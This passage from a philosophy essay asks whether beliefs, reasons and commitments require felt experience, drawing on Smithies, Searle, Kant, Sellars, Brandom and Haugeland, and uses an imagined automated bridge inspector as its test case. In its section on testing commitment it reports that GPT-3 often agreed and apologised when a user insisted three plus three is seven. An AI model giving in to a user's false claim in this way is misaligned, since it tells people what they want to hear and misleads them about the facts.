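In an earlier essay, "The Labor of the Inhuman" (2014), Negarestani treats being human as a commitment. Like other commitments, it has consequences that people don't foresee when they take it on, and these may require them to revise their idea of what a human being is. If he is right, finding no self in the brain doesn't remove what makes someone a mind, because that was never inside the brain alone. People may construct minds together through a shared practice, but perhaps only beings that feel can take part in it.

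### Who keeps the promise?

On Monday an engineer promises a village that she will inspect its bridge on Friday. If she has no self that lasts from Monday to Friday, it may seem that nobody who exists on Friday made the promise, and that the villagers have no one to complain to if the inspection doesn't happen.

The dialogue with King Milinda contains an answer. A thief tells a judge that he has stolen nothing from the owner, because the mangoes he took are not the ones the owner planted. The king sees that this is no defence, because the stolen mangoes grew from the planted ones. Nagasena uses the case to explain how someone can deserve punishment for what they did in an earlier life, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a single week. The engineer on Friday has developed from the engineer on Monday. She has the memories and training she had on Monday and much the same body, and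 her signature is on the letter to the village.

The promise binds the engineer only if the villagers can tell who owes them an inspection, and she can recognise that she owes it and act on that. A nemocentric engineer could do her part, because she would still have a model of the system she is, and that model could include the fact that this system made the promise. The villagers can identify her by her name, body and history.

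A hidden self would add little. Suppose people did have selves, and the engineer's was replaced by another on Wednesday night, leaving her memories and habits unchanged. Nobody would notice, including the engineer. The villagers would still rightly expect her on Friday, and she would have no excuse for staying at home.

Keeping track of a person takes more than a list of promises with a name beside each. If a district engineer promises in her official role to inspect a bridge and then retires, her successor has to inspect it. But if she promised to attend a villager's wedding, her successor can't go in her place. People need to know which changes a promise survives, and they learn this from the practice of promising, not by checking whether a self is still there.

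A machine could go through some changes that the practice has never had to deal with. Suppose the bridge inspector promises to monitor a bridge, and the program's owner then copies it and runs both versions. Each has the same record of having promised. The villagers could hold both to the promise or assign the job to one, but they would have to decide, because there is no further fact about which is the real promiser. Someone who believes in selves would say that there is such a fact, but would be no better able to discover it.

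## The case that rationality needs felt experience

The villagers can decide which copy of the bridge inspector owes them an inspection only if a copy can have obligations. Brassier leaves this open, because he never shows that a system without experience could follow rules and revise them for reasons. The philosopher Declan Smithies argues, without appealing to selves, that such a system could not even have beliefs. He thinks a state can give someone a reason only if it is conscious or is connected to conscious states in the right way.

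### Three views about zombies

In *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, Smithies distinguishes two kinds of zombie. A functional zombie works just like a conscious thinker. A cognitive zombie really thinks, which means that it has beliefs and reasons with them. He asks whether we can conceive of each without confusion, and takes no position on whether either could exist. Philosophers' answers depend on how they think the concepts of thought and consciousness are related:

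| View | Functional zombies conceivable? | Cognitive zombies conceivable? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive analysis of consciousness: to be conscious is to have states with a certain role in thinking | No | No |
| Phenomenal analysis of cognition: to think is to have states with a certain relation to consciousness | Yes | No |
| Bifurcationism: neither concept explains the other | Yes | Yes |

Block, a bifurcationist, thinks science can explain thought in causal terms even if consciousness remains a mystery. His example is Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*, who functions as people do at the level of everyday psychology but has a silicon brain. Block thinks we have no idea how to find out whether Data is conscious. He would still say that Data thinks, because Data's inner states play the right part in producing his behaviour. If Smithies is right, nobody can fully explain thought without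 explaining consciousness too.

Smithies agrees that Data might feel nothing, but he denies that an unfeeling Data would believe anything. On his account, a belief is a disposition to make conscious judgements. An engineer may believe that a girder is cracked while she is asleep or thinking about lunch. This counts as a belief because she would judge the girder to be cracked if the question came up, and there is something it is like to make that judgement. Believers usually act on their beliefs, but Smithies doesn't think they have to. He cites Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures rooted to the ground who take a deep interest in the weather but are incapable of any behaviour.

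If the Weather Watchers make sense, belief doesn't require behaviour. But this doesn't show that belief requires experience, since there might be more than one way to be a believer. Smithies needs a further argument, and he considers two.

### Does meaning depend on experience?

The older argument starts from the fact that thoughts are about things. Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, defends what he calls the connection principle: any unconscious state that is really about something must be accessible in principle to consciousness. His reason is that thoughts have "aspectual shape", meaning that they represent things under some aspects and not others. Someone can believe that Superman is strong without believing that Clark Kent is, although they are the same man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) gives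 a simplified version of Searle's argument:

1. Every state that is about something has an aspectual shape.
2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, have an aspectual shape.
3. So every state that is about something is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

The second premise rests on the idea that causes alone can't settle exactly what a state is about. An example Saul Kripke published in 1982 shows why someone might think so. Suppose the bridge inspector adds up the weights of lorries and has so far dealt only with numbers below 57. Given 40 and 12, it prints 52. This fits addition, but also "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. For lorries of 68 and 57 tonnes, the right total is 125 if the inspector means addition and 5 if it means quaddition.

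An engineer could enter 68 and 57. If the inspector prints 125, she can rule out quaddition, but not a similar rule that differs from addition only for numbers too large for the inspector to process. If it prints 5, it may have malfunctioned or correctly applied its own rule, and she can't call the result a fault without first deciding which rule it was following.

The same doubt arises about the engineer, whose brain is also finite, yet she surely means addition. Some philosophers conclude that experience must settle which function she means, because thinking of addition feels different from thinking of quaddition. Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, quotes their slogan that "content determinacy is fixed phenomenally". The inspector feels nothing, so on this view its "total" would have no definite meaning of its own, and would mean the sum of two numbers only because engineers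 interpret it that way.

This solution is hard to accept because it is unclear what the feeling would have to be like. Most people add all their lives without hearing of quaddition, yet a feeling they have while adding 40 and 12 would have to determine the right answer for numbers they will never think of. The solution also creates a problem for anyone who believes that everything is physical. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if all the physical facts together don't settle meaning but experience does, then experience is not purely physical.

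Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle never explains why a state must be connected to consciousness to be about something. They also doubt that he can state his principle in a way that is both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. To conflict with cognitive science, the principle must say that each unconscious mental state could itself have been conscious. But becoming conscious often changes what a state does. People with a word on the tip of their tongue can often guess its first letter and number of syllables, whereas people who remember the word just say it. These may be two different states, in which case the unconscious one could never have been conscious.

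A weaker principle is only that a creature with no conscious states at all could not have states about anything. This is the version that would exclude the bridge inspector. Fodor and Lepore find this principle plausible, and they think cognitive scientists can accept it because the creatures they study are all conscious at least some of the time. But they add that nobody, including Searle, has explained why it should be true.

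Smithies rejects even the weaker principle, because he thinks science needs representations that have nothing to do with consciousness. Noam Chomsky explains how people understand sentences by crediting them with knowledge of grammatical rules that they can't bring to mind. David Marr explains vision as a series of computations that turn two flat retinal images into a representation of solid objects. Smithies also mentions honey bees and desert ants, which seem to have perceptual systems that represent their surroundings, though whether they feel anything is an open question. Searle regards talk of unconscious rules in such theories as, at best, "speculative neurophysiology". Smithies replies that we should believe in whatever our best explanations require.

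Smithies admits that this leaves him with a lot to explain, since no one has shown how causes alone could give a state a definite meaning. He mentions David Lewis's idea that some things are more eligible than others to be what a thought is about, as addition presumably is compared with quaddition. Smithies assumes that this or some other solution must work. On that assumption, the bridge inspector can represent the crack as ten centimetres long, and a zombie can represent a great deal about the world, but Smithies denies that these representations give them reasons.

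### From being open to criticism to being conscious

His own argument has two premises:

1. Every belief plays a rational role, which means that it gives the believer reason to draw some conclusions and not others.
2. A state plays a rational role only if it is conscious or its content is accessible as the content of a conscious state.

Every belief is therefore either conscious or has content accessible in this way. A zombie has no conscious states, so it has no beliefs.

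The first premise doesn't require people to reason well. An engineer who condemns a bridge because she dislikes its designer reasons badly, and other people can criticise her for it. If her visual system misrepresents the depth of a girder, it has made an error, but it would make no sense to call it unreasonable. Smithies calls what a visual system does computation and reserves the word "thinking" for what the person does.

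Saying that beliefs belong to the person and computations to parts of the person does little to explain this difference, because we would still need to know what makes a state belong to the person. Smithies sees two possible explanations, consciousness and functional role. The best functional explanation he finds comes from the philosopher Stephen Stich, who pointed out that beliefs combine freely with one another in inference, while the states inside the systems for language and vision are largely isolated.

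In Stich's example, someone believes that if a certain rule of grammar holds, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. This person's language system uses the rule, but only unconsciously. The person doesn't infer that Chomsky is mistaken, and nobody could blame them. If they also believed that the rule holds, they would be rationally committed to the conclusion.

The unconscious rule in this example is both isolated from the person's beliefs and inaccessible to consciousness, so Smithies changes one feature at a time. In the first case, the person would consciously judge that the rule holds, but never connects this with their belief about Chomsky. They are failing to draw a conclusion they ought to draw, so the state is a belief despite its isolation. In the second case, the state combines freely with the person's beliefs, so they conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but they would not consciously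 judge that the rule holds. This seems irrational, because they have drawn a conclusion from half of the premises it needs. Smithies infers that the state is not a belief, however well it connects with beliefs.

He concludes that no amount of functional detail can give a state a rational role if its content isn't accessible to consciousness. The example doesn't establish this. A person who can't judge that the rule holds presumably also can't state it when asked why Chomsky is mistaken, or give it up when someone refutes it. These failures could explain why the person's conclusion looks unsupported, whether or not feeling matters. To isolate feeling, we would have to imagine someone who states the rule, defends it and gives it up when shown counterexamples, without any experience of judging. The bridge inspector is in this position with the crack, and philosophers disagree about whether the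 inspector has reasons.

Smithies also argues more generally from the view that a belief is rational, roughly, if it would survive ideal critical reflection. People who reflect on their beliefs can use only what they find by introspection or work out by pure reasoning, so a state they can't introspect doesn't affect what it is rational for them to believe. He adds that people can introspect a state only if it is conscious or gets its identity from its relations to consciousness.

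In *Rationality, Consciousness and Cognition*, Mărășoiu asks why rationality should depend on reflection. People rarely form beliefs by reflecting, and usually reflect only afterwards. For example, an engineer changes her mind about a girder by looking at it rather than by examining her beliefs about it. Mărășoiu still accepts Smithies's conclusion, but would support it by appealing to people's responsibility for their beliefs.

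Mărășoiu finds it harmless to say that introspection reaches only conscious states and states connected with them, and Smithies says only that this claim is plausible. But the case of the bridge inspector depends on it. If introspecting means finding out which of one's own states led to a conclusion, and being able to report and revise them, then a program might do it without feeling anything. If introspecting has to involve experience, then the inspector can't introspect, but we would need another argument to show that critical reflection requires this kind of introspection.

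### The person who guesses without being asked

Smithies applied these ideas to perception in his 2019 book, *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*. According to Howell's review of the same title, the book's main argument is that phenomenal consciousness plays a role in justification that nothing else can fill. Smithies summarises the part about perception in *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*, on The Brains Blog, starting with blindsight patients who report no experience at all in their blind field. Until they learn that their guesses are reliable, these patients tend not to form beliefs about what is there. This seems perfectly reasonable, because their problem is with their sight and not their reasoning. But if the unconscious information gave them evidence, they would be ignoring it, and so would not be fully rational. Smithies concludes that the information gives them no evidence.

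Real blindsight patients have to be prompted to guess, and a critic might think this is why their information is useless as evidence. Block's imagined superblindsighter doesn't need anyone to prompt him. In one version, he has learned to prompt himself, but people with ordinary sight don't have to do that. In the version that matters here, the belief that there is an X on the left simply occurs to him, and at first he doesn't know that such beliefs are reliable.

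Smithies thinks this belief is unjustified. He compares it to a case where a surgeon has secretly implanted a device in your brain that registers objects behind your head. A doctor holds up some fingers there and asks how many there are. You would probably get it right, but you would have no reason to believe one answer over another. Finding yourself confident that there were three would not give you a reason either. On this view, the superblindsighter is less rational than the ordinary blindsight patient, who at least suspends judgement.

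If the superblindsighter were justified, he could also be justified in believing "There is an X on the left, and I have no justification for believing so." Smithies calls such beliefs "abominable conjunctions" and holds that nobody can be justified in having one. People with normal sight avoid the problem because they can notice that there seems to be an X, realise that this justifies believing there is one unless something counts against it, and conclude that they are justified.

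Eric Thomson replied in a comment on the post that the superblindsighter may be justified without knowing it, since outside observers can see that his beliefs depend on the facts in the right way. The superblindsighter would then believe something more modest, such as "There is an X, but I don't know whether I'm justified in thinking so." Smithies answered that this is unstable, because someone who has no view about whether a belief is justified can't rationally keep it. Thomson said he does this all the time. Neither persuaded the other, and the example probably won't persuade anyone with a settled view on whether reliability is enough for justification.

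In *Book Symposium*, Miyazono distinguishes actual blindsighters from stipulated ones, which also matters for the bridge inspector. The superblindsighter's belief looks bad largely because we stipulate that he knows nothing about his own reliability, whereas the inspector knows when to trust its measurements. Smithies accepts that a blindsighted person with comparable knowledge can reason that there is probably an X. He would deny that the inspector can do this, but only because he thinks it has no beliefs to reason from. The superblindsighter has many conscious beliefs, so his case can't show that the inspector has none.

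The philosopher Jessie Munton raised a different problem in the same discussion by imagining a superblindsighter who gets a faint feeling whenever one of these accurate beliefs forms, and who learns to rely on it. If that feeling were enough, the rich experience of seeing would be incidental, and experience would only indicate that a reliable ability was at work. One might then wonder why a signal without any feeling couldn't indicate the same thing.

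Smithies replied that such a feeling can support an inference about one's own reliability but can't justify a belief directly, as seeing does. Feelings of confidence can themselves be unjustified, whereas a visual experience needs no justification. He attributes the difference to the "presentational force" of perception, which faint hunches lack. This is a reasonable account of seeing, but it means that feeling alone doesn't justify a belief. It also leaves open why the feeling of making a judgement should be what turns a representation into a reason.

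### Access without feeling

Perhaps a conscious state gives someone a reason because the information is available to them, and the feeling contributes nothing. Access consciousness would then be enough. Block defines access consciousness partly by the "rational" control of action and speech. Smithies, in *Attention is Rational-Access Consciousness*, objects that Block puts the word in quotation marks and uses it only to exclude the kind of control found in blindsight. Smithies distinguishes causal access, in which information can influence what people think and say, from rational access, in which it is available to them as a reason that justifies what they think and say.

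The superblindsighter has causal access to the X, but Smithies thinks he has no rational access to it, because only a feeling of confidence distinguishes his beliefs from guesses, and "justification is not so easy to come by". Tyler Burge holds that people can have rational access to information without any phenomenal consciousness of it. For instance, someone planning a shopping trip is guided by their knowledge of opening hours even if they never think about it. Smithies replies that this knowledge counts as a reason because the shopper could consciously judge that the shop closes at six. He adds that rational access comes in degrees and is greatest when the shopper actually makes the judgement.

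Smithies is right that influencing a belief differs from justifying it. Sellars and Brandom agree, but they explain the difference by what a speaker can do with the information. If glare on the lens makes the bridge inspector overestimate a crack, the glare influences its report without being one of its reasons. The measurement is a reason because the inspector can cite, defend and withdraw it. This explanation distinguishes causal from rational access without appealing to feeling. Smithies would say that the measurement is also only a causal influence, because the inspector feels nothing, but this assumes what he needs to prove.

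In *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, he acknowledges that because he takes the connection between consciousness and rationality to be fundamental, he can't derive it from anything deeper and can only show how well it fits with our other beliefs. Someone who doesn't share his intuitions about the cases has little reason to accept it. Berger, in *Perceptual Consciousness Plays No Epistemic Role*, rejects the connection for perception, arguing that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for perception to provide evidence.

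### Pseudobeliefs and zombie lawyers

David Chalmers once suggested subtracting from the idea of belief whatever experience it involves. He called what remains "pseudobelief". A zombie engineer would have the pseudobelief that the girder is cracked, and this would lead her to close the road, just as a belief would. Chalmers thought in 1996 that pseudobelief could explain most of what belief explains, though according to Smithies he later moved away from bifurcationism. If pseudobelief could explain all of it, the dispute over whether the zombie "really" believes anything would only be about how to use the word "belief".

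Smithies agrees that the word "belief" doesn't matter, and he accepts that there may be several useful concepts of belief, some of which apply to zombies. But he thinks pseudobelief can't make a zombie open to rational criticism.

Raleigh, in *Comments on Smithies*, argues that this is inconsistent with Smithies's case against Searle, in which Smithies accepts unconscious representations because science can't do without them. Raleigh asks us to imagine a world of zombies who are physically identical to us and behave as we do. It would contain zombie lawyers whose arguments were more or less plausible, zombie jurors deciding whether a defendant was guilty, and zombie scientists who made better or worse use of their evidence. To make sense of what they did, we would have to describe some of them as rational and some of their claims as justified. Smithies could reply that the zombies had only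 an imitation of rationality, but Raleigh says Smithies should then also say that unconscious states have only an imitation of representation.

Smithies could reply that predicting behaviour is different from criticising it. People often predict a chess program's next move by working out which move is best, and this doesn't commit them to thinking the program has reasons. An economist could use a theory of rational choice to predict zombie markets without believing that any zombie ought to sell.

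This reply works better for the markets than for the laboratory. When one zombie scientist tells another that he has misread a graph, we have to assess her argument to find out whether he has. A faulty printer could produce a good argument by accident, but the zombie scientist also withdraws her objection when he shows her the original data, and she looks for the same mistake in her own papers. Smithies has to say that nobody in the zombie world has ever given a reason for anything, even though its history of science is indistinguishable from ours. Some people will accept that, but it is a lot to accept for the sake of a connection that he can't explain.

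Raleigh also finds it hard to see how an engineer's belief that she is in pain could depend on the pain, as it should. This dependence seems to require that the pain help cause the belief. But her zombie duplicate, which feels no pain, comes to say "I'm in pain" through exactly the same physical causes, so the pain seems to make no difference to what the conscious engineer says or believes. Chalmers answers that the link between an experience and a belief about it need not be causal, for instance because the experience may be part of the belief. Raleigh regards this as a somewhat obscure change to the usual idea of basing a belief on a reason.

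Smithies can partly avoid the problem because he says only that zombies are conceivable and takes no position on whether they are possible. If they are impossible, the pain might be one of the physical causes of what the engineer says. This would explain how people's beliefs can depend on their experiences, but it would not show that a system with no experiences has no beliefs.

### Justified belief and public commitment

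Smithies says that people are "rationally committed" to what follows from their beliefs. He means that someone's beliefs, taken together, require them to draw a conclusion, even if they have never mentioned it. People also make commitments by speaking, and they can commit themselves this way to a claim they aren't justified in believing.

An engineer might tell the authority that a bridge is unsafe because she dreamt it would collapse. She has no good reason to believe this, but if she then waved a lorry across, she would still be going back on what she said. In Brandom's terms, she has a commitment without an entitlement, and her colleagues can hold that against her. A contractor who lies about the strength of a bridge is also committed to what he says, even though he doesn't believe it.

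So if the bridge inspector merely lacks a justified belief about the crack, it is still committed to its report. But the engineer and the contractor have many other beliefs and understand what their words imply, whereas a zombie, according to the 2012 paper, has no beliefs at all and never reasons. If that is right, the inspector could never withdraw a claim because of evidence, and it could not distinguish claims that someone has supported from claims that they haven't. It would not be keeping score in Brandom's sense, and its report would not be a commitment, just as a strain gauge's reading is not.

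The book's claim that justification depends on experience has milder consequences on its own. Someone could accept it and still think that the inspector understands its words well enough to make claims. The inspector would then often be bound by what it says, but would never have adequate reason to say it. The engineer could still hold it to its claims, but she could not accept the crack's growth as the inspector's own reason for its verdict. She would have to check the measurements herself, or trust them because the inspector had been right before.

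## The case that self-consciousness or caring is required

If the engineer can't accept the crack's growth as the inspector's own reason, something more is needed for a reason to be a thinker's own. Smithies thinks it is consciousness. Followers of Immanuel Kant think a reason belongs to a thinker who can recognise it as theirs. The American philosopher John Haugeland required instead that a reasoner care whether it gets things right. The Kantian requirement or Haugeland's might exclude the bridge inspector even if feeling as such is irrelevant.

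### The "I think"

In the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787), Kant writes that the "I think" must be able to accompany all my representations. Suppose one engineer has measured a crack at ten centimetres, another remembers that the last survey's figure was four, and a third knows that the surveyor worked in inches. Together they know enough to conclude that the crack has hardly grown, but none of them can do so until one person has all three facts.

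Storing the three facts in one place isn't enough either, since a filing cabinet could do that. O'Shea (2017) explains in *Thought, Freedom, and Embodiment in Kant and Sellars* that Kant distinguishes a succession of thoughts from the thought of a succession. Someone has to take the facts together and judge what they show. Kant calls this unity apperception, and the "I think" expresses it. He says only that the "I think" must be *able* to accompany a thought, so the engineer needn't think about herself whenever she reads a gauge.

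*Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* (Rousse 2026) uses the example of a food truck. Impressions of a darkening sky, a smell of rain and a closing window can pass through someone's mind without them judging anything. To judge that the truck is closed, they have to treat these impressions as evidence, and they ought to withdraw the judgement if the window opens again. A cat that expects food when it hears a tin opener presumably feels some anticipation. But like a dog that sees smoke and expects fire, it can't ask whether its evidence is good.

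Later Kantians argue that judging includes knowing that one judges. Richard Moran and Matthew Boyle start from how people answer questions about their own beliefs. An engineer who is asked whether she believes the bridge is safe will normally think about the bridge, not about herself. She knows what she believes because she has made up her mind. Boyle contrasts this with someone who learns of their own implicit bias by watching how they behave. They can report the bias as a fact about themselves, but they don't endorse it. Sebastian Rödl goes further in *Self-Consciousness and Objectivity* (2018), holding that judging something and thinking that one judges it are a single act.

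Christine Korsgaard makes a similar claim about action in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Like McDowell, she holds that people can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. Once they ask, they can't settle the question by how strong the desire is. If an engineer had to study her own behaviour to discover why she closed a bridge, a crack in it might have caused her decision, but it is hard to see how the crack could have been her reason.

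This can't mean that every reasoner needs the concept of a thought, since the people in Sellars's myth reasoned with one another before they had it. A Kantian can reply that these people could still say "I said the footbridge was sound, and I take that back." That seems to be all the self-consciousness a public commitment needs. The bridge inspector would have it if it could distinguish its own claims from the engineer's and identify which ones it had to defend.

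### Must this self-consciousness be felt?

Rousse distinguishes pre-reflective self-awareness, in which an experience is present to someone as theirs without any judgement about it, from reflective self-consciousness, which is the ability to make up one's mind and answer for the result. A cat has only the first. Rousse thinks that human reflection depends on felt experience, but reports that Eric Schwitzgebel and Peter Railton have suggested that a system might have reflective self-consciousness without felt experience, which would make it a moral agent that nobody could wrong.

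Kant's argument gives no reason to rule this out. It concerns what a thinker must do with several pieces of information to judge, not how doing so feels. A self-model of Metzinger's kind does not provide the unity Kant has in mind, since a robot vacuum cleaner can represent its own position in a room without judging anything.

Rousse lists four things an artificial system would need to do. It must keep its assertions as standing commitments, notice when they conflict with one another or with new evidence, and be motivated to resolve such conflicts in favour of the truth. It must also revise a claim because something has shown the claim to be wrong, not merely change its output when its input changes.

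The last requirement is hard to test with a single correction. The engineer could falsely tell the inspector that the old survey recorded the crack in feet. If the inspector accepted this as readily as it accepted the correction about inches, she would have grounds to doubt that it had ever revised anything for a reason. If it checked the survey and kept its figures, she would have some evidence that it had. Neither result would show whether it felt anything. Of Rousse's requirements, only the motivation towards truth seems like it might need feeling, and that motivation is close to what Haugeland means by caring.

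### A thinker of unknown nature

Sellars took the title of his lecture *this I or He or It (The thing) which thinks* (1970) from a phrase of Kant's. According to O'Shea, Sellars finds in Kant the claim that I know that I think, and what I think, without knowing what sort of being I am. Kant allows that my thoughts might belong to a series of different subjects, each passing its memories to the next. He compares this to one elastic ball striking another and transferring all its motion to it. The "I" would be the same throughout, because each subject would think of the earlier thoughts as its own.

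Kant still believed he could show that the thinker is not a material substance, but Sellars drops this claim. If the "I think" describes only what a thinker can do, then the thinker may turn out to be a living human body. O'Shea stresses that this is Sellars's revision and not a reading of Kant as a materialist. By the same reasoning, the "I think" can't rule out that the thinker is a machine, which somewhat helps the case for the bridge inspector.

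Sellars distinguishes a thinker from a person. He describes a thinking mechanism, "a mind which conceptualizes, but only in response to challenges from without", and always according to fixed dispositions. Like a computer, it starts its own searches when data arrive, so it isn't wholly passive. Sellars calls this "relative spontaneity", because something else has caused the mechanism to search as it does. The philosopher Robert Pippin objects that Kant's account of thinking excludes thinking automata from the start. Maraguat's *Apercepción y sistemas causales* (2007) defends Sellars against him.

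On Sellars's account, a person can also act for the sake of a principle. Suppose an engineer will lose a contract if she reports a crack. She can reason from "Let me now promote my own happiness" and stay silent, or from "Let any of us do what promotes our common good" and report it. She must affirm one of these principles herself, knowing that she must then give up what the other supports. Sellars doesn't think she must escape the laws of nature to do this. He denies that people are passive with respect to their own past, even if it determined what they do. According to O'Shea, Sellars ends the lecture with Kant's agnosticism, leaving open the possibility that our consciousness of acting on principle is an illusion.

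The automated bridge inspector has no contract to lose, so nothing tempts it to lie, which could count in its favour. But Kant thought that "ought" does not apply to a perfectly good will, because such a will has nothing to overcome. A system with only one aim is in a similar position, because it has no other aim that could conflict with the first. If it can never sacrifice anything for the sake of a true report, it is unclear what calling it committed adds to calling it reliable.

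### Testing a commitment under pressure

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) tries to measure a system's commitment by what it will tolerate. The paper begins with Akeel Bilgrami's view that a commitment is more than a tendency to behave in some way. Someone can be disposed to become addicted to a drug, for example, without being committed to taking it. On this view, committed people criticise themselves or accept criticism when they fall short, and are prepared to try to do better.

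Nobody can yet detect such attitudes by examining a machine's internals, so Fleig-Goldstein looks for a purely behavioural test. The tester picks a goal and an environment, then finds the constraints that limit a system's performance, such as limited memory, hunger or a misleading instruction. A system is "resource-rational" if it does as well as anything could under those constraints. It has a *meta-reflective capacity* towards the goal if it stays resource-rational when the tester changes the constraints. For example, a rule for choosing chess moves may be the best available to a program that looks five moves ahead but a poor one for a program that looks fifty moves ahead. If a program is given enough memory to look fifty moves ahead and keeps using the old rule, it lacks the capacity.

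Fleig-Goldstein claims that this capacity is both necessary and sufficient for a normative commitment to the goal. Most commitments have limits. One vegan eats meat when a restaurant serves nothing else, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. One commitment is stronger than another if the constraints that defeat it are a proper subset of those that defeat the other. This is only a partial order, because a vegan who gives in to hunger and one who gives in to social embarrassment may not be comparable.

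Dogs can have weak commitments on this account. Some leave the food on the table even when the temptation grows, though most give in too soon for anyone to hold them responsible. Their guilty look is poor evidence of a stronger commitment, because dogs also give it when they have done nothing wrong but expect a scolding. Fleig-Goldstein also contrasts two older language models, GPT-3 and GPT-4. When a user insisted that three plus three is seven, GPT-3 would often agree and apologise, whereas GPT-4 kept answering six. Fleig-Goldstein counts GPT-4's persistence as a limited commitment to rational norms. Some image generators did worse than either model, since when asked for a room with no elephant, they drew an elephant, apologised when corrected, and drew another.

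The proposal is useful because an engineer could carry out such tests on the bridge inspector. She could smear its lens, halve its computing time or hide the old survey, and see whether it found another way to judge the bridge. But the tester supplies the goal, so the test may presuppose what it is meant to detect. A stream that flows round a fallen tree does well at reaching the sea. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that the stream might have a very weak commitment, as would a toaster that ordered more bread when it ran out. Yet if the tester had chosen "wear away the banks" as the goal, the stream would have done well at that too. The tester sets the standard, and nothing about the stream makes falling short of it the stream's own failure.

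The difficulty is sharper with two people who both eat meat on the desert island. One thinks it wrong and does it anyway, while the other thinks veganism has an exception for survival. Fleig-Goldstein says that a drug that increased willpower, or a documentary about farming, might stop the first person but never the second. But if the documentary did stop the second, it may have removed a weakness or changed their mind, and the tester could tell which only by already knowing what that person was committed to. The drug is a better test. If it also helps people stick to diets, exercise and get up early, the tester can establish that it increases willpower without first knowing anyone's view of meat. The tester then doesn't have to assume the commitment being tested, but still has to know about people's other aims.

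A second circularity appears in Fleig-Goldstein's discussion of apologies. Someone might adapt perfectly but never admit a mistake. Fleig-Goldstein replies that meta-reflection is the capacity "to recognize an error as an error". The official definition doesn't require this recognition, since a system can stay at its best under changing conditions without recognising anything. If the capacity includes recognition, the account explains commitment by an ability that already involves grasping a norm, and if it doesn't, the stream counts as having commitments. Critics raise much the same problem for Brandom about scorekeepers' attitudes, and a behavioural test doesn't solve it. It is better to treat the test as evidence of how robust a commitment is, once there are other grounds for thinking the commitment exists.

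### Haugeland on giving a damn

Haugeland would look for those grounds in what a system does when its claims conflict. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, his 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, he discusses what makes a thought be about something in its own right, and not just because someone else has given it a meaning. He thinks that whether the thought is right or wrong must depend on the thing itself. Scientists achieve this by taking risks. They have skilled ways of observing, and their laws allow only some of the results they could conceivably observe, so what they observe can conflict with their laws. Astrologers rarely face such conflicts.

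A contradiction has no effect on people who don't care about it. Suppose the bridge inspector measures a crack as twelve centimetres long in May and ten in June. Cracks in steel don't heal, so either one figure is wrong or somebody has repaired the girder. A system that stored both figures and did nothing about them would have contradicted itself without being troubled by it. Haugeland says that someone who "didn't give a damn" about such conflicts couldn't be a scientist. Caring, in this ordinary sense, means working to find out which figure is wrong.

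If cracks seemed to shrink on bridge after bridge, and no repair or faulty lens explained it, the inspector might have to stop measuring cracks from photographs altogether. Haugeland thinks that some people must, at least sometimes, be able to face giving up a whole practice like this, even one they have devoted their careers to. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* criticises his account for staying too close to the view that people settle a practice's standards by convention. Haugeland's favourite example, chess, encourages this worry, because players can keep a rook from moving diagonally simply by refusing to count it as a move, whereas insisting that a crack has stayed the same length does not make it so.

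Haugeland was confident that computers can't take responsibility in this way. He argues that a person can refuse on grounds of conscience to follow a rule, but a computer can't refuse to execute its highest-priority program. He calls it "absurd, and even vile" to suggest that a conscientious refusal is just another high-priority rule. This argument is hard to reconcile with his reply to Searle earlier in the interview. Searle had argued that a person could follow a program for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any Chinese. Haugeland answers that nobody expected the processor to understand, only the whole system. By the same reasoning, the processor's inability to refuse doesn't show that the whole system can't refuse, just as an engineer can refuse to sign a false report even though her nerve cells can't refuse to fire.

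### Is caring a feeling?

Haugeland describes caring mostly by what people do. They insist on an answer, keep looking for it even when that takes sacrifice, and finally give up what they can't defend. An engineer who drives back to a bridge on a Friday evening to remeasure a crack may feel nothing but boredom, yet she cares more about the bridge than a colleague who feels dreadful about it and goes home. So caring can't be a feeling someone has at the time. It might still require the ability to have feelings, if an engineer who wouldn't be horrified by a collapse would count as indifferent.

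Helm (2017), in *Truth, Objectivity, and Emotional Caring*, objects that Haugeland's treatment of this deep kind of commitment as an individual matter cannot make sense of a world that people share. On Helm's account, people make the commitment jointly, and it consists in rational patterns of emotions such as resentment, gratitude, guilt and trust. People can take responsibility for how they understand the world only because others can hold them responsible for it. For example, if an engineer trusts her colleague's measurements and he invents one, she will resent it and he ought to feel guilty.

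This explains why a single flash of guilt isn't caring, but it leaves the bridge inspector's case undecided. If the pattern matters because it leads people to check, blame, make amends and rely on one another again, then an unfeeling system could in principle have a counterpart to it. That would be impossible if the pattern has to consist of felt emotions, as Rousse thinks caring does. On Rousse's view, a system without experience might act with dependable moral competence, but it would have no "experiential skin in the game" and so couldn't give a damn about being wrong. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) makes care a condition of understanding anything at all, so on that view a system that couldn't care would lack understanding as well as a motive.

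Rousse's claim plausibly describes what we ordinarily call caring, but it doesn't follow that commitment requires caring in that sense. The engineer relies on a colleague's caring because it makes him look for mistakes that nobody has pointed out, and report them when it would be easier not to. If the inspector did this just as persistently, even when it had to give up some other aim, it would show the kind of insistence that Haugeland's argument about science requires. The engineer might still reasonably deny that anything mattered to the inspector.

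### Norms that begin with staying alive

Enactivists, who explain the mind by the activity of living bodies in their surroundings, think that things can matter to a creature before it has emotions or language. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) set three conditions for an autonomous agent. It must produce or at least sustain itself as distinct from its surroundings. It must have norms that arise from this activity. And it must be the source of its actions, adjusting how it interacts with its surroundings according to those norms.

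A bacterium meets all three. Its metabolism continually rebuilds itself and the membrane that separates the bacterium from the water. Because this process can fail, sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, whatever any observer thinks. When it swims towards more sugar, it acts on a standard of its own. The stream has no such standard because there is no condition it must maintain to go on existing.

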